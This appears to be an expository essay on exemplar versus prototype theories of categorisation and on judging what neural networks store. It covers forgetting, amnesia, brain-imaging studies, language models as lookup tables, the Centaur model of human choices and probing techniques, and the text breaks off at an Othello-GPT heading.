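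A similar test seemed at first to be evidence against exemplars. In 1998 Michael Erickson and John Kruschke taught people to sort rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. A simple rule covered most of the rectangles, and two exceptions had categories of their own. The critical test compared two new rectangles equally far from the rule's boundary, one of them closer to an exception. If people generalised from the exception, they should have put the closer rectangle in the exception's category more often. They put the closer rectangle there 11 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time. Erickson and Kruschke's own model, which combines a rule system with an exemplar system, accounted for 97.7 per cent of the variation in choices, compared with 89.9 per cent for the generalized context model.

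Nosofsky and Johansen noticed that the displays had included numbers giving the exact height and position. People might have stored these numbers along with the shapes, which would have made rectangles that looked alike less similar in memory. When Nosofsky and Johansen repeated the experiment without the numbers, people put the closer rectangle in the exception's category 34 per cent of the time and the other one 4 per cent. The combined model now accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation with eight free parameters, and the exemplar model for 97.3 per cent with three. Both analyses left out people who had not learned the categories well. Nosofsky and Johansen kept 96 of 156 people, and Erickson and Kruschke kept 62 of 187.

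These experiments make it unlikely that a bare lookup table is all people remember about individual items. They support the claim about information more directly than a good overall fit does, because a single old item changes people's answers to new ones. They don't settle the format, because an old item also changes the answers to similar new ones in the model with links.

Similarity to stored items may still explain only part of how people categorize. In a study by Lance Rips, people imagined a round object three inches across, a size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they knew of. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that quarters hardly vary in size. Nosofsky and Johansen suggested that people use a stricter measure of similarity for categories with little variation. They gave reasons why a good learner should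 do this, but it also adds a parameter to their model.

Another worry is that the materials are artificial. *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* addresses this by comparing the models on types of rock. The experiments included large categories and delayed tests, which should have favoured the prototype model, but the exemplar model still did better.

### Forgetting

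People usually forget particular items faster than they forget the gist, so a shift from prototypes to exemplars during learning would be the reverse of what happens in forgetting. Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, proposed that the usual experiments cause this shift by showing every item equally often from beginning to end. In daily life, something that has not appeared for a long time is less likely to appear again. Their example is words in newspaper headlines. It therefore makes sense to forget old items in daily life but to remember them in an experiment that keeps showing them.

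Devraj and colleagues tested the idea with Smith and Minda's nonsense words, using 616 trials and 60 people in each condition. The control condition showed all 14 words equally often. In the realistic condition, a new word appeared every 35 trials, came up often at first, and then returned at longer and longer intervals. They grouped these trials by how long ago the word had first appeared. In the control condition, accuracy rose from 62 to 73 per cent and the exemplar model's advantage grew. In the realistic condition, accuracy fell from 92 per cent soon after a word's introduction to 81 per cent at the end, and the exemplar model's advantage shrank. They concluded that people adapt to their surroundings and rely less on exemplars when they are less likely to need them.

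Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, explain both trends with stored exemplars that fade at the same rate in both conditions. In their simulation, a record's strength is

M = t^(−0.7)

where t is the number of trials since the learner last saw the item. The strength is 1 after one trial, 0.2 after ten and 0.04 after a hundred. Suppose she last saw all the other words ten trials ago, the mismatch value is 0.2 and γ is 1. Her accuracy then depends on the age of the record like this:

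| Trials since she last saw the word | Exception | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 71% | 91% |
| 100 | 34% | 86% |

As in Hintzman's simulation of forgetting, accuracy falls least for the prototype and most for the exception, because only the exception's own record supports the correct answer. The person's answers come to look more like those of someone who uses a prototype, even though she has not stored one.

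Hutchinson and colleagues simulated learners with a single forgetting rate and reproduced both trends that Devraj and colleagues had found. They also showed that the exceptions account for most of the changing difference between the models. This would explain why the two models' fits followed nearly identical courses when Devraj and colleagues removed the exceptions, and why the exemplar model's advantage grew when they used four exceptions instead of two. Devraj and colleagues had taken this as a sign that people use exemplars when they need them. But people might use exemplars throughout, and the exceptions might only make this visible.

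Devraj and colleagues had also tried an exemplar model with forgetting, and it did no better than the basic one. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect this was because Devraj's group fixed the forgetting rate in advance. When the rate was free to vary, the forgetting model fitted better than either basic model and at least as well as a mixture of prototypes and exemplars that had more parameters. Hutchinson and colleagues prefer the forgetting model because it is simpler, but accept that the data cannot rule out the mixture. The dispute is only about which model best predicts choices, and the experiments don't settle it.

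### Amnesia

People with amnesia have great difficulty remembering new experiences, usually because of damage to the hippocampus or nearby brain regions. If categorization depends on records of particular items, they should also have difficulty learning categories. In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia had no such difficulty, at least with categories of dot patterns.

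Knowlton and Squire showed amnesic patients and healthy people 40 distortions of one pattern. They then showed them the pattern itself, new distortions of it and 40 random patterns, and asked which belonged to the same category as the ones they had studied. In a separate memory test, participants saw five random patterns eight times each and later tried to pick them out from five new ones. Compared with the healthy people, the patients did significantly worse on the memory test but almost as well at classifying. Knowlton and Squire proposed that the brain has one system for remembering particular items, which amnesia damages, and another for learning categories, which may work by forming a prototype.

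This seemed to refute the idea that people store exemplars, because exemplar theorists had used the same records to explain both categorisation and recognition. In Nosofsky's 1991 experiment with cartoon faces, a single exemplar model predicted both kinds of judgement. In that model, a person recognises an item as old when its summed similarity to everything in memory is high enough. Losing the records should therefore harm both kinds of judgement.

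Nosofsky and Zaki replied in 1998, in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, that amnesia might blur the records without destroying them. This would impair recognition more than classification, because a person has to tell an old item apart from similar new ones to recognise it, but not to classify it.

Suppose one category contains the six distortions of 000000 from the earlier example, and a second contains the six items that differ from 111111 on one feature. A healthy learner has mismatch values of 0.2 and an amnesic one has 0.5. In the recognition test, each learner sees an old item, 100000, beside a new one, 110000, and picks one as old with a probability proportional to its summed similarity.

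| Task | Healthy learner | Amnesic learner | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the unseen prototype 000000 | Over 99% | 94% | 50% |
| Pick the old item | 72% | 56% | 50% |

The amnesic learner classifies the prototype well but recognises old items only a little better than chance, although she has every record the healthy learner has. This is partly because recognition is the harder task in this example. Nosofsky and Zaki fitted Knowlton and Squire's results closely this way, using lower sensitivity for the patients. They also tested healthy people after various delays, assuming that delay would blur their memories too, and found a pattern much like the difference between healthy people and patients.

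However, if sensitivity fell to zero, every mismatch value would be 1 and the learner would have to guess at both classification and recognition. The explanation is therefore hard to reconcile with the results of E.P., a profoundly amnesic man who classified dot patterns almost normally but could not recognise old ones better than chance, even after seeing a single pattern 40 times in a row.

Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery argued that E.P. might have learned the category during the test. Half or more of the test patterns resembled one another and the rest were random, so an attentive person could notice the cluster without remembering anything from the study phase. *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* reports an experiment in which they led students to believe that patterns had been flashed too quickly to notice, when none had been shown. The students still classified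 the test patterns better than chance. *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory* calls this induced profound amnesia, because the students had no memories of training items to use. Defenders of separate systems dispute both this explanation and Nosofsky and Zaki's, and the students' success doesn't prove that E.P. learned the category this way.

*Memory Processes in Classification Learning* (1994) reports that amnesic patients learned to classify dot patterns as well as healthy people did, but were severely impaired at learning which of three Italian Renaissance artists had painted a picture. The healthy people recognised the paintings very accurately and the dot patterns only moderately well, so they may have classified the paintings by remembering individual ones. This fits a theory with two systems, one of which remembers individual items.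 It may also fit a theory with a single memory store that is less precise in amnesic patients, if telling the artists apart requires finer distinctions than classifying the dot patterns.

The amnesia experiments are relevant to both information and format. They make it unlikely that people classify dot patterns by consciously recalling studied items, but exemplar theorists never said that they do. The patients might be using blurred records of those items, a prototype or changed links. As it stands, Ashby and Rosedahl's model would not explain these results, because its links change only after feedback, which Knowlton and Squire's participants did not receive.

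### Brain scans

Two models that predict the same choices may still differ in their internal quantities. Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, used such differences to compare exemplar and prototype models. They chose representational match, the summed similarity between the item on the screen and everything the model has stored, in any category.

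In the earlier example, category A contains 111, 110 and 011, and category B contains 000, 001 and 100. An exemplar model with mismatch values of 0.2 and a prototype model with values of about 0.56, 0.2 and 0.56 predict exactly the same choices, but their representational matches differ:

| Item | Chance of answering A, both models | Match, exemplar model | Match, prototype model |
|---|---|---|---|
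| 111 | 94% | 1.49 | 1.06 |
| 110 or 011 | 83% | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| 010 | 61% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 101 | 39% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 001 or 100 | 17% | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| 000 | 6% | 1.49 | 1.06 |

The learner's choices could never distinguish these two possibilities, but her brain activity might. If some activity were equally strong for 111 and 110, it would follow the exemplar column. If it were clearly stronger for 111, it would follow the prototype column.

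Mack and colleagues trained 20 people on Medin and Schaffer's nine-shape arrangement, then scanned them while they classified all 16 possible items without feedback. They fitted the exemplar and prototype models to each person's choices and used each model to calculate a match value for every item. They trained a statistical program to predict these values from patterns of brain activity, and tested it on scans left out of the training. Behaviour favoured one model for only one person. The brain data favoured the exemplar model for 13 people and the prototype model for one, with no clear difference for the other six. The average correlation between the values predicted from brain activity and those calculated from the model was 0.67 for the exemplar model and 0.46 for the prototype model.

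To check whether the method favours the more complicated model, Mack and colleagues simulated brain activity in which a small share of the signals followed one model and the rest were noise. The method identified the right model whichever of the two they used. It also selected the exemplar model over an even more flexible alternative, so complexity alone doesn't explain the result.

Inferring stored exemplars from a matching signal takes more assumptions. The researchers calculated the match using attention weights and sensitivity estimated from choices, and they compared only two models. In Ashby and Rosedahl's model, a learner's links already contain the sums in the exemplar column. The two links from the unit for 110 have a total strength of 1.49, the same as the match, although the learner has no record of 110. Activity that follows the exemplar column could therefore come from a learner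 who stores exemplars or from one who has these links. The scans don't particularly support Ashby and Rosedahl's model either, because the regions that Mack and colleagues singled out were at the side and back of the brain, not in the striatum, where the model places learning.

Familiarity could also produce the signal. In the table, the exemplar match is 1.49 for every item the learner has studied and 0.72 for the two she hasn't. A brain region that only registered whether she had seen an item before would follow the exemplar column perfectly, even if she classified with a prototype. The values vary more in real experiments, but studied items still tend to have a higher exemplar match. Only an intervention could show that the signal helps to produce her choices. The scans therefore support the claim about information better than the claim about format.

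### Both at once

Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova used similar methods in 2018 but found that a prototype model fitted both choices and brain activity better than an exemplar model. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, and in the front part of the hippocampus tracked how closely items matched a prototype. Their categories were more coherent than those Mack and colleagues used, which may have encouraged people to form prototypes.

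In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (2020), Bowman, Takako Iwashita and Zeithamova then designed a task to encourage both kinds of memory. Participants learned two species of cartoon animal with eight two-valued features. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype on two features, which made the categories coherent. Participants studied the animals with their names and received no feedback on guesses, which the researchers hoped would draw attention to individual animals. Participants took four short tests during learning and a longer one at the end.

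During learning, people classified 83 per cent of old animals correctly and 77 per cent of new animals that were equally far from the prototype. A prototype model doesn't predict this difference, because it treats the two alike. Yet the prototype model fitted choices better overall, and by the final test it was the better model for 66 per cent of people. During learning, brain activity tracked exemplar match in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex that Mack and colleagues had also identified, and prototype match in the two regions from the 2018 study. In the final test, only the prototype signals remained, and the advantage for old animals was no longer significant.

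The researchers concluded that people can form both kinds of representation at once. While people were learning, the evidence was clearer for exemplars than for prototypes. In the two frontal and parietal regions, exemplar match was significantly stronger than prototype match. In the regions supposed to hold prototypes, prototype match was detectable, but it was significantly stronger than exemplar match only in the final test, and only in the hippocampus. In comments published with *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, the reviewers proposed a stronger test. Each model predicts which items should produce similar patterns of activity, and the researchers could compare all these predictions with the patterns recorded during the tests, instead of relying on one number per item.

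Later studies agree more about the presence of both signals than about where they are. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (2022) describes a task with one category of abstract patterns and finds both signals in the same people. It places prototypes mainly in visual and parietal areas, and exemplars in the hippocampus, among other places. It finds prototypes very unlikely to be in the hippocampus or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* (2026) reports on autistic adolescents, whom researchers had expected to rely on individual examples. Most relied on prototypes, and still did nine months later. Their prototype signals appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex but not in the front of the hippocampus, and their exemplar signals appeared in the cuneus, a visual area at the back of the brain.

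The tasks differed, so the same kind of memory might depend on different regions in each. But if a prototype signal can appear in the hippocampus in one experiment and almost certainly be absent in another, hippocampal activity alone doesn't show that a person is using a prototype.

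## Judging a neural network by its outputs

An artificial neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. To train one, a researcher feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and does this millions of times. Nobody writes a rule or a list of answers into the weights, so people who wonder what a network has learned usually look at what it gets right. They say that it has memorised a famous poem if it can complete it, and that it has learned the rule for addition if it adds two long numbers correctly. In both cases they infer what the network has stored from its correct answers, as psychologists do with people.

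### Language models as lookup tables

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Some critics think it is little more than an enormous lookup table. Gallistel and King described neural networks in general this way in 2009, saying that experience rewires a network and so gives it a new table. Yetman collects later versions of the claim. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that a language model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to respond coherently to changing and unfamiliar inputs. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues described a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training text, guided by how they tend to combine. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues said in 2024 that these models only reproduce patterns from their input.

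As Yetman points out, the 2021 description has two possible meanings. It may just describe the task of producing words that fit the statistics of a body of text. Any method that does this well would match the description, including one that uses rules. Or it may mean that the model draws its words at random from a stored table, which is a claim about what is inside the model.

The table could not be exhaustive. A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each holds about 1.1 × 10^12 bits, or roughly 2^40. At Shieber's rate of 16.7 bits of speech a second, a table of that size could cover only 2.4 seconds of speech, or about eight words. Anyone who calls such a model a table must therefore mean a table of fragments and a procedure for joining them.

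The idea is still worth taking seriously, because networks can memorise. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large image-recognition networks can learn the labels of a huge set of pictures even when those labels are random. Random labels follow no rule, so the network must have retained something about each picture.

Yetman uses the 13 × 12 argument against the table view. He argues that some language models do well on inputs unlike any they were trained on, so they are not using only a table. His two examples are Othello-GPT, a network that learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello, and an experiment on colour that Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick published in 2022.

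Computers describe a colour with three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue. Orange is (255, 165, 0). Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty of these codes with their names, all from one part of the colour range, and then asked it to name codes from a different part. They counted the model as correct if the right name was among its three most probable answers.

| Codes and names | Correct |
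|---|---|
| Normal | 34% |
| Rotated, so that every code has a new name but colours keep their relations to one another | 36% |
| Shuffled at random | 13% |

The rotated condition is the most important because the model had probably seen many of the normal pairs in its training text but is unlikely to have seen the rotated ones. If it had relied on remembered pairs, it should have done about as badly in the rotated condition as in the shuffled one. It seems instead to have used the relations between colours, which rotation preserves. The scores are modest, partly because the marking was strict (answering "wine" for "dark red" was marked wrong). The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what language models can do, but its design is still good.

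Yetman accepts that language models sometimes use tables. He cites a 2024 study by Hirokazu Kiyomaru and colleagues, which found that memorisation is more common in larger models and for text that appears often in training. The same model can recite the opening of a famous novel from memory and work out the name of a colour instead of looking it up.

### Approximate retrieval

A defender of the table view can drop the requirement that an input match an entry exactly. Subbarao Kambhampati describes what language models do as approximate retrieval, and Walid Saba compares them to a table that puts similar inputs in the same bucket and gives them similar outputs. The program that translated "kitty" works this way. Such a table responds to new inputs, so the objection that bare tables fail to generalise does not apply to it.

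As with that program, Yetman counts the buckets themselves as representations. This is fair on his definition, but it gives his opponents much of what they wanted. People who say that a model "only retrieves" usually mean that it finds similar cases rather than applying a general rule. An exemplar model also finds similar cases, and Yetman's reply would count it as using representations. His argument therefore rules out a bare table but leaves open whether a model compares stored cases or follows a rule.

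The colour experiment also raises some difficulty for the retrieval theorist. In the rotated condition, the most similar codes in the prompt come from the wrong part of the range and have the wrong names, so buckets based on the numbers alone would give wrong answers. To give the right ones, the buckets would have to reflect how colours are arranged relative to one another. A system with such buckets has stored the structure of the colour range, whatever we call its method of retrieval.

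In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang similarly compared a language model to a blurry compressed image of all the text on the web. Yetman accepts the comparison but denies that it competes with his view. Any system that predicts a sequence well can be used to compress it, so we can't infer what format a model uses from the fact that it is a compressor. It may have compressed its text by finding the rules that generated it.

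### Rules and similar examples

Psychologists had designed experiments to distinguish people who follow a rule from people who compare examples. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Erin Grant and Thomas Griffiths adapted these experiments for neural networks. In simplified form, the test uses items with two binary features, and only the first feature determines the category. One learner sees 00 in category A and 10 in category B. Another sees the same two items and also 01 in category A. Both then classify 11.

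A learner who has found the rule will answer B either way. An exemplar model with mismatch values of 0.2 answers B 83 per cent of the time after the first kind of training (0.2/0.24), but only 45 per cent of the time after the second (0.2/0.44). The extra example fits the rule, but it pulls the answer towards A because it resembles the test item. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard networks behaved more like the exemplar model. They also separated this tendency from any tendency to learn some features more readily than others.

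Stephanie Chan and colleagues used a similar test later that year on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can draw on its weights, which are set during training, or on examples in the prompt. Small transformers trained on artificial items generalised from their weights mostly as if by a rule, and from the prompt mostly as if by comparing examples. Language models trained on ordinary text, however, also followed rules when the examples were in the prompt, and larger models did so more. Chan and colleagues suspected that the many rule-like patterns in language encourage this. They found that small transformers also became more rule-based after training on data with such patterns.

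We can conclude more about storage when examples are in a prompt than when a network learned from them in training. The prompt is a record of each example, so the only question is how the model uses them. We can't see any such record in the weights. If an extra training example shifts a network's answers, the network may have stored that example, but the same shift would occur in Ashby and Rosedahl's model, where each example only strengthens links. "Exemplar-based" is therefore a good description of how these networks generalise, but it is doubtful that it describes what they store.

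Later experiments suggest that the same kind of network can behave either way, depending on its training. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to predict a hidden formula's next output from a few examples of its inputs and outputs. Networks trained on a small number of formulas behaved as if they were choosing among those formulas. Networks trained on more than a certain number did about as well on new formulas as a standard statistical method that doesn't assume a list of formulas.

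In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained language models on text from which they had removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days", an unusual construction in which "a" and an adjective come before a number and a plural noun. The models still gave these phrases a higher probability than versions with the words in the wrong order. The researchers traced part of this ability to related phrases such as "a few days". The models could not have retrieved a construction that was missing from their training text, which is strong evidence against a table of constructions. But a model could pass the test either by generalising from similar phrases or by using a rule of grammar.

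A network can also follow a rule that nobody intended. Yetman discusses a 2019 finding by Tom McCoy and colleagues about BERT, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to classify the second sentence as following whenever that sentence used only words from the first. By this rule, "the doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "the doctor paid the actor". The shortcut gives the right answer on many ordinary test questions, including ones the model has never seen, so a high score on new questions of the same sort would not reveal it. Researchers had to write questions on which the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers.

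### Orbits without Newton

A network can produce accurate outputs without having a structure that seems necessary for producing them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Because all the data came from Newton's laws, this accuracy might suggest that the network had discovered them.

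The researchers tested this by giving the network a new task, predicting the pull between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this pull is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had been using this law, it should have needed little further training. The researchers trained it further on a small share of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

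The researchers then trained the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one of these laws, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass but not on distance. The search program was not the cause, because it recovered the correct law when the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities.

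Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, which measures how a network tends to generalize from little data. They choose a structure that the network might have learned, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board. They create many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on that structure, train the network briefly on each, and look at its answers to new inputs. If the network has learned the structure, it should treat two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board, and usually distinguish them when they lead to different boards.

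On this test, transformers that had learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello gave matching answers for identical boards only about 70 per cent of the time, no better than transformers with no training on the game. They tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. A network that only has to produce a legal move doesn't need to tell such boards apart, so it may have kept only the information it needed.

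Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks "behave as if they develop task-specific heuristics". This careful wording is necessary because the test still measures only behaviour, in this case what a network does after further training. A network could in principle contain a structure that brief retraining fails to use. But the test is much more demanding than prediction alone, since a network that based its predictions on Newton's law should have learned the force easily.

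In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the trouble arose partly because the original network received positions as thousands of separate codes, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring codes stood for neighbouring places. They gave their own transformers ordinary coordinates, then varied how many earlier positions each network received.

This matters because there are two good ways to predict an orbit. Johannes Kepler had found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, so a network that sees a long stretch of the path can work out the ellipse and continue it. A network that sees only the last two positions cannot do this reliably, but it can use Newton's method. Without gravity, the planet would just repeat its last step. Gravity adds an acceleration a, so after a short interval Δt

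next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a · (Δt)²

Liu and colleagues checked how well they could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from the activity inside each network, where 1 is perfect:

| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

So a network without Newton's law may have a different, orderly structure rather than a jumble of unrelated tricks. The network with the long view also predicted distant positions more accurately, because small errors disturb an ellipse fitted to many points less than they disturb a force calculated from two. An observer who judged the networks only by their predictions, and took accuracy as a sign of Newtonian physics, would have picked the wrong one.

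### A network that predicts people

The networks so far were the subjects of experiments, but a network can also serve as a model of human subjects, as the generalized context model has for decades. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built one called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama, Meta's 70-billion-weight language model, and collected the results of 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each session in plain English, including what the person saw and which key she pressed. Then they trained a small set of additional weights to predict the key presses.

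They tested Centaur on participants it had not trained on, and compared it with the untuned Llama and with specialised psychological models, among them the generalized context model. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised model in all but one experiment. It also did well on changes to the experiments themselves. In one, a story about magic carpets replaced a story about spaceships; in another, people chose among three options where similar experiments had offered two; and a third tested logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had left out of the training data. They report average log-likelihoods, which convert into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made:

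| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to simulate participants in experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. In a task that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was last rewarded, the simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two, as real participants do. Simulating participants this way is harder than predicting a real person's next choice from their earlier ones, because errors can build up.

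Their institute announced the work under the title *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. That is a realist reading, but the table above supports only an as-if one. Centaur's victory over the generalized context model also shows that a good fit is weak evidence about storage. The exemplar model had long been the best predictor in its field, which was one of the main reasons for believing in stored exemplars. Nobody knows what Centaur contains, but if prediction were enough, psychologists would now have to believe in that instead of stored exemplars.

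### Whether Centaur attends to the task

Some critics suspect that Centaur takes a shortcut by predicting people's choices from their earlier ones. This can work because some people tend to repeat their last answer and others tend to alternate. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could still beat specialised models when they removed the description of the task. When they removed the earlier choices, it did worse than those models on some tasks.

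In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks where it had predicted human choices especially well. Given only the earlier key presses, it still beat the specialised models on two of the four. They also replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur did not follow the order and beat the specialised models on all four tasks, though it did better with the original text. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not really understand instructions.

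The false instruction is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the text still showed that participant pressing other keys. A person predicting the next key from the same text would also do well to ignore the instruction. The result with key presses alone is more troubling, because a model that predicts choices without any information about the task cannot be imitating how people do the task.

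Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the test on a larger scale with models of their own. They trained fourteen smaller language models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. The figures show how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained, averaged over eight of the models:

| What the model could read | Advantage kept |
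|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The same layout, with vague words such as "a shape" for what people saw and were told | −12% |
| Little more than the earlier choices | −26% |

In most experiments, then, earlier choices are not enough, and the models depend on what the participants saw. Oh and Gobet also changed the order of earlier trials. This made little difference when the trials were independent and a large difference when each offer depended on the previous answer, as it should.

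A model that only lacked information could guess and score zero. A negative score requires predictions that are confident and wrong, so some of the collapse may come from the strange wording and not from the missing information. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that such models generally succeed by using earlier choices as a shortcut, although Centaur may still use this shortcut in the tasks where Xie and Zhu found it.

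Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion weights could predict new participants' choices as well as their copy of Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many weights. The models' performance differed on 18 experiments of kinds they had not been trained on, where only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices.

### Whether prediction explains anything

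A model could use the right information and still work quite differently from a person. Bowers and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind and behaves absurdly in experiments where those limits matter. O'Grady (2025) describes two of their tests in a news story for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and it could produce reaction times of one millisecond. Jeffrey Bowers compares it to a digital clock that shows the same time as a clockwork one, although their mechanisms have nothing in common.

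The digit test is good evidence against a realist reading of Centaur. People forget long lists because of how their memory works, and any model that shared the mechanism would forget them too. The test is weaker evidence against Centaur as a predictor, since nobody has to use the model outside the range of experiments where it has proved accurate.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think the deeper problem is Centaur's flexibility. This is the old worry about free parameters on a much larger scale. No established theory of the mind allows memories that grow stronger the longer they are left alone, or lists that become easier to remember as they get longer. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn to predict such data as easily as it learned to predict real people, so its success with real people is not a sign that it has captured anything about them.

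Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted people better than it predicted artificial agents. In a game where participants had to guess another player's moves, it guessed 64 per cent correctly when the other player was a person and 35 per cent when it was an artificial agent, much as human participants had done. But this shows only that training on people gave Centaur a human-like weakness. Orr and colleagues ask what it would have learned from impossible data, which could be tested by training it on such data.

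Centaur's success with other measurements doesn't settle the matter either. Its uncertainty about a choice is a better predictor of how long people take to choose than the specialised models' uncertainty is. But Binz and colleagues obtained the predicted times by fitting a statistical formula to that uncertainty, not by counting steps in Centaur's calculations, so the times can't be used to test one procedure against another the way Sternberg's were. Centaur's internal activity also predicts brain scans slightly better than Llama's does, with an average gain in correlation of 0.007 for people reading sentences.

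*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a ratio to measure how far a model behaves like people without working like them. The ratio is the model's score for human-like behaviour divided by its score for meeting the constraints that theories of human learning impose. The paper treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that the resemblance lies mainly in the outputs. The ratio's validity depends on the accuracy of those theories, which psychologists mostly chose because they predicted behaviour.

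The paper's claims are more modest than the publicity. According to Orr and colleagues, an early version presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and the published version softened this. Binz and colleagues now describe Centaur as a step towards a theory, and say that someone still has to translate it into one. They defend it mainly as a tool that researchers can use to try out an experiment before they recruit anyone, or to find where an existing theory goes wrong.

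Oh and Gobet defend their own models in the same way. They deny that such a model explains how anyone makes a choice, but think it can estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. A psychological theory that predicts much less than that is missing something.

In an experiment described by Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. On a measure where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of them, people had preferred a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers revised the rule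 to weigh the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability together, and it scored 71.7. A short formula and a network with 70 billion weights now predict these choices about equally well, so the choices alone are no reason to think that people work like the network.

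## Looking for the stored structure inside a neural network

Psychologists who want to know whether a learner has separate records or summed links can watch her choose, scan her brain, or study people with brain damage. A researcher studying a neural network can record every number inside it, change one, and ask the same question again. If two networks gave identical answers, she could delete one stored element from each and compare the damage. But no number is labeled as an average or as the record of item 110, so she has to work out what each one does. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

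### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a feature off a network's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three units, whose average activity is 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the network processes text about cats. A probe for cats can multiply each unit's current activity by its average and add up the results. A state of 1, 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0.94, and a state of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08, so the first is much more likely to come from a text about cats.

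To build a probe for a real network, a researcher runs the network on thousands of inputs whose features she knows and records the activity at one layer. A training procedure then finds the multipliers that best predict the feature, and she tests them on inputs she held back. A linear probe like the one for cats only multiplies and adds. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network, so it can find less obvious patterns, but it might also compute the feature from other information in the activity instead of finding it there already. Researchers therefore often train the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does just as well on that network, its success is little evidence of what training put into the original one.

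A successful probe shows that the activity carries information, but the network might not use it. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and has to give their sum. One internal unit holds x + y, another holds x − y, and the output copies the first unit. A linear probe can recover x exactly by adding the two units and halving the result. But if the researcher raises the second unit by 10, the probe's reading of x rises by 5 and the output does not change. The network never uses x by itself, just as the learner with summed links never uses the fact that she saw 110.

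Raising the second unit is an intervention. In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal state so that the probe reads something different, lets the network finish its calculation, and looks at the output. The output has to change in the way it should if the network uses the state for what the probe reads from it, since almost any large disturbance would change it somehow. Yetman proposes this test to find out whether a system can exploit the information it carries.

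### Othello-GPT

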